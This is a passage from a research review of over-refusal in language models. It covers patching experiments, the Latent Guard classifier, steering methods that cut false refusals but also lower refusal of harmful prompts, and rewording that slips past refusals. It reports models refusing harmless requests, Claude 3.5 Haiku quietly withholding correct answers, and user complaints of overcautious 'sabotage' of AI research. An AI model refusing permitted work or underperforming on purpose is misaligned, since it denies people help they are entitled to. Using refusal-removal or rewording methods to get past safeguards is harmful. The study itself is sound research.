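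The reasons a model gives are weak evidence of why it refused, as Llama 2's excuses for not making a teddy bear showed. Llama 3's career advice is a little more informative. It shows that the correct meaning was available to the model by the time it wrote that advice, though not why it refused.

Two experiments by Zhang and colleagues also support different conclusions. In one, they inserted harmful words into prompts and, in a separate chat, asked Qwen3.5-4B to name the word that didn't belong. On prompts where the model named the word more than 90% of the time, refusal rose about as much as it did overall, so the model refused more often even when it could identify the word as out of place.

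The other experiment used 20 harmless prompts that Qwen almost never refused, and appended words that strongly promote refusal. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words, and in 98.6% of the refusals Qwen treated the added word as part of the user's request. So Qwen may misread a request while answering it, even if it can identify the stray word when asked.

Nonviolent wording can also cause a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the text that remains in harmful training examples after the explicitly harmful words are removed. The harmless requests that models refused were closer to this remaining text in activation space than the harmless requests they answered. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with phrases such as "what steps" and "without getting caught". Deleting these phrases from 57 wrongly refused prompts lowered refusal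 by 4 to 50 points, depending on the model. Some of that drop may have occurred because deleting "without getting caught" changes the meaning of the request.

### How patching could separate them

The test uses a refused prompt, "How do I kill the lights?", as the recipient and an answered one, "How do I turn off the lights?", as the donor. "Turn off" is usually two tokens and "kill" is one, so replacing "turn off" with a single word such as "dim" would align the two prompts better.

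At "kill", the model has processed only "How do I kill", so its activations there are the same whether the next words are "the lights" or "my neighbour". The model can't identify the right sense of "kill" until it reaches "lights", and any misreading of the whole phrase must occur at that word or later.

Patching the verb in the first layers just changes the word, as with "bomb" and "pie". The refusal should end whichever explanation is right, so this result can confirm that the pair works but can't show which explanation is correct.

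Patching the middle layers at "lights" and the question mark is more informative. If the model has misinterpreted the request, the activations there should represent a wish to hurt something, and replacing them with the donor's should end the refusal. If the model has interpreted the request correctly and "kill" affects the template tokens directly, the model should still refuse after the patch, because the template tokens can still attend to "kill".

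Neither result would be conclusive. Hu and colleagues' position maps suggest that a refusal signal can pass through several tokens before reaching the end of the prompt. If the cue from "kill" travels through "lights", replacing the activation there will end the refusal even though the model interpreted the request correctly. And if the model combines "kill" with "lights" separately at the template tokens, it could still misinterpret the phrase after the patch.

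A narrower patch would help with the first problem. At the question mark, researchers could replace only the activation's component along the harmfulness direction with its value from the donor run. This should correct a misreading but leave a cue for refusal in place.

| Donor activation copied into | If the model misreads "kill" | If it refuses on the cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Verb, first layers | Refusal ends | Refusal ends |
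| "lights" and question mark, middle layers | Refusal ends, unless template tokens repeat the misreading | Refusal remains, unless the cue passes through these tokens |
| The same tokens, harmfulness direction only | Refusal ends, with the same exception | Refusal remains |
| Last template token, late layers | Refusal ends | Refusal ends |

No published study appears to have run this sweep on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The closest, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, patched single heads at the final token only, so its results can't show where in the prompt a refusal begins.

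They asked Llama-3.1-8B to do harmless tasks with sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Unlike in "kill the lights", the word "kill" has its ordinary violent meaning here, and the request is harmless because of the task. A model that refuses may have overlooked the task, but it hasn't misread the word.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) tested part of the method by patching activations between contexts that give the same word different meanings. The patches had little effect in early layers and a strong effect in late layers, where Llama-3.2-3B's top predictions overlapped by more than 95% with those for the context that supplied the activations. A strong effect so close to the output doesn't show when the model resolved the word's meaning, and the same limit applies to refusal.

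*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) patched heads that detect harm and measured how much other heads contributed to refusal. In five of six models, copying the detection heads' output from a harmful run into a neutral one raised that contribution, and copying in the opposite direction lowered it. Patching accounted for roughly 20% to 71% of the gap between the two runs, depending on the model and direction. If a model refuses a harmless request such as "kill the lights" because it mistakenly judges the request harmful, the same heads should be active on that prompt, and replacing their output should weaken the refusal.

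The sweep should also include MLP outputs. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), copying MLP outputs from harmful runs into harmless ones generally increased the evidence for refusal at the end of the prompt, and copying them from harmless runs into harmful ones decreased it. Zhang and colleagues found that late MLPs supplied 73% of the effect of a harmful word at the last tokens before Qwen3.5-4B's reply, while attention from those tokens directly to the word supplied 1%. Attention may have brought in the information earlier in another form, which the MLPs then converted, so the 1% doesn't rule out a direct route from the word.

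### Harmless to the model, but refused

Zhao and colleagues found that refused harmless prompts group with accepted harmless ones at the last token of the instruction. If the model had taken "strangle" to mean violence, it should have placed the prompt nearer the harmful group. This finding is the best available evidence on the two explanations, and it favours the one that models refuse such requests because of surface cues.

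The researchers turned this comparison into a classifier called Latent Guard. It scores a new prompt the same way, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless reference prompts, and labels the prompt harmless if the average score over all layers is negative. It uses activations that the chat model already computes, so it doesn't need a second model.

The table compares the method with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The table shows how often each correctly classified a prompt as harmless, first on XSTest prompts that the chat model had refused, then on safe messages from ToxicChat, a collection of user conversations.

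| Chat model | Latent Guard, refused XSTest | Llama Guard 3, refused XSTest | Latent Guard, safe ToxicChat | Llama Guard 3, safe ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 100% | 84.4% | 35.3% | 92.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 78.5% | 50% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 91.6% | 50% | 80.1% | 92.6% |

Latent Guard was right far more often on the refused prompts. These prompts are all harmless, though, so a classifier that labelled everything harmless would score 100%. With Llama 2, Latent Guard also detected 93.9% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered, so it wasn't labelling everything harmless. With Llama 3 and Qwen2, it detected only 59.3% and 54.6% of such prompts.

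The ToxicChat results are a bigger problem because, with Llama 2, Latent Guard wrongly labelled nearly two-thirds of the safe messages harmful. It had correctly labelled every refused XSTest prompt harmless. Zhao and colleagues attribute the ToxicChat errors to a narrow set of reference prompts. The harmless centre included XSTest prompts that the models had accepted, which may have helped Latent Guard on the rest of XSTest. The test sets may also have been small, since the two Qwen2 scores are close to 11/12 and 6/12.

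Latent Guard labelled 21.5% of Llama 3's refused harmless prompts as harmful. The model may have refused some of these because it represented them as dangerous. It could still refuse other prompts that it represents as harmless, and an average over many prompts can hide a minority that it misclassified. Patching would be most useful if researchers ran it separately on the prompts that Latent Guard labels harmless and those it labels harmful.

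All three chat models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues warn that the findings may not extend to larger models. A more capable model may misread "kill" less often, in which case surface cues would explain a larger share of its mistakes. It may also have learned to ignore those cues.

### Withholding an answer without refusing

A model can also give less help than it can without saying that it refuses. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Guessing would give about the same accuracy, so the model wasn't consistently picking the wrong option.

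Haiku still seemed to encode which answer was correct, since an internal feature for correct answers remained more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The researchers traced the problem to attention heads that normally pick out the correct option and pass it on.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and takes most of its information from the best matches. In ordinary questions, a query for the answer matches the key of the correct option. After harmful text, a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" became active in the query. Together with features for harm in the keys, it weakened the match with the correct option. The heads then attended about equally to both options, and often slightly more to the wrong one.

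Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not work reliably, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that Haiku's assessment of harm may be spread over more layers than its response to that harm, which would make the response easier to switch off. They present the work as preliminary.

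The questions were harmless but had a harmful stated purpose, so Anthropic may have wanted the model to withhold the answer. The experiment shows a model acting against what it represents as correct, which the surface-cue explanation also requires, but it isn't an example of over-refusal. In Haiku, a signal associated with refusal interfered, and the model's knowledge of the answer was largely intact.

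In November 2026, users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the problem to overcaution. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades answers about this research when it serves the model, but said that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. The complaints are anecdotal, and there is no evidence that the mechanism in Haiku explains them. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that counts refusals, such as XSTest, wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would record no refusals.

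### Reducing false refusals and the cost in safety

Subtracting a general refusal direction reduces over-refusal, but also makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests. In 2024, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues proposed a more selective method, which is to find a vector for false refusals and remove only that. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the work closest to their own.

The more such a vector overlaps with the direction for refusing harmful requests, the less selective it can be. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. If a harmful request moves an activation 10 units along the harmful-refusal direction, removing the over-refusal direction would take away 10 × 0.41², or about 1.7 units, and leave 8.3. Most of the signal for refusing the request would remain, but a harmful request close to the model's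 refusal threshold could still get through.

The researchers also found that the over-refusal direction changed with the task, so a vector from wrongly refused translations may not stop the model from wrongly refusing sentiment questions. They tested a method that steers the model within a known harmless task, such as translation, and compared it with removing the general refusal direction.

| Change to the model | Model | Refusal of harmless prompts | Refusal of harmful prompts |
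|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the general refusal direction | Llama-3.1-8B | 55% to 25% | 65% to 20% |
| Steer according to the task | Llama-3.1-8B | 55% to 0% | 65% to 30% |
| Subtract half of a word-based refusal shift | Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% to 85.7% | Down 0.6 points, within the margin of error |

Steering by task removed every over-refusal in this sample and reduced safety less than the general method did, but refusals of harmful prompts still fell by more than half. The researchers advise using it only for tasks that a developer has already identified as harmless. They ran each evaluation once, and their original set contained only 48 over-refusals, so the method may not remove every over-refusal in a larger sample.

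The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who fixed the strength of their change in advance and set a limit of two percentage points on any loss of safety. The measured loss was small, but so was the reduction in over-refusal. On one of their two safety benchmarks, the uncertainty was slightly too large to rule out a loss above the limit. The models and prompts differ from those in the other rows, so the table doesn't show which method has the best trade-off.

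Conditional steering also depends on detecting the right requests, which CAST often failed to do in PatchBench. The benchmark would be suitable for testing methods that remove refusals too. Besides the ten harmless neighbours of each harmful request, Canesse and colleagues generate 19 variants that keep the harmful intent, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. A method that corrects false refusals should leave the model refusing the 19 harmful variants and answering the ten harmless neighbours.

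Rewording a request can reduce over-refusal without changing the model. *DDOR* (2026) describes a program that finds the smallest phrase responsible for an over-refusal and has another model replace it with a safer equivalent. The choice of replacement seems to matter little. In another of Zhang and colleagues' synonym tests, a randomly chosen synonym without harmful associations lowered refusal by 4 to 24 percentage points, and choosing the synonym least associated with refusal lowered it by only another 2 to 8 points.

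Zhang and colleagues found that appending words that seem reassuring, such as "educational" and "professional", to prompts did not reduce refusal. Words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", lowered the refusal rate on wrongly refused prompts by 30 points, but the model then answered in that style. *DDOR* expects models to keep rejecting harmful requests after rewording, but Zhang and colleagues found that rewording also makes models less likely to refuse some harmful requests.

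### Differences between induced and natural refusals

*Refusal mechanisms* describes a patch that makes a model refuse to discuss pies by copying activations from a harmful request. Those activations can include a correct judgement that the original request was harmful. In Zhao and colleagues' study, most of the harmless prompts that were refused had no judgement of harm in their activations at the end of the instruction. A patch at that position may therefore cause refusal through a judgement that is absent when a model refuses a harmless request to strangle options.

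An ordinary request about pie also contains no word that would trigger a mistaken refusal. In a natural over-refusal, the model computes the refusal from a cue in the prompt, such as "kill" in a question about lights. Patching the bracket or the template tokens skips much of this computation, so it can show what the model does once a refusal signal is present, but not how the cue produced that signal.

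The push toward refusal may also differ in strength. Many natural over-refusals are borderline, with the same model refusing on some attempts and answering on others. An activation from a bomb request, or a large steering vector, can push a model far past its refusal threshold. Components that make no difference after such a strong push might decide the outcome in a borderline case, and a sweep using the bomb and pie requests would miss them.

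Researchers could make the induced refusal more realistic by choosing a harmless donor. In a model that refuses "How do I kill the lights?", they would copy activations from that request into "How do I dim the lights?" and see which copied activations cause a refusal. Neither request is harmful, so a refusal couldn't come from a correct judgement of harm in the donor. The copied activation would contain the model's mistake, and comparing its value along the harmfulness direction with the value in the ordinary "dim" run would show whether the model had misjudged the "kill" request as harmful.
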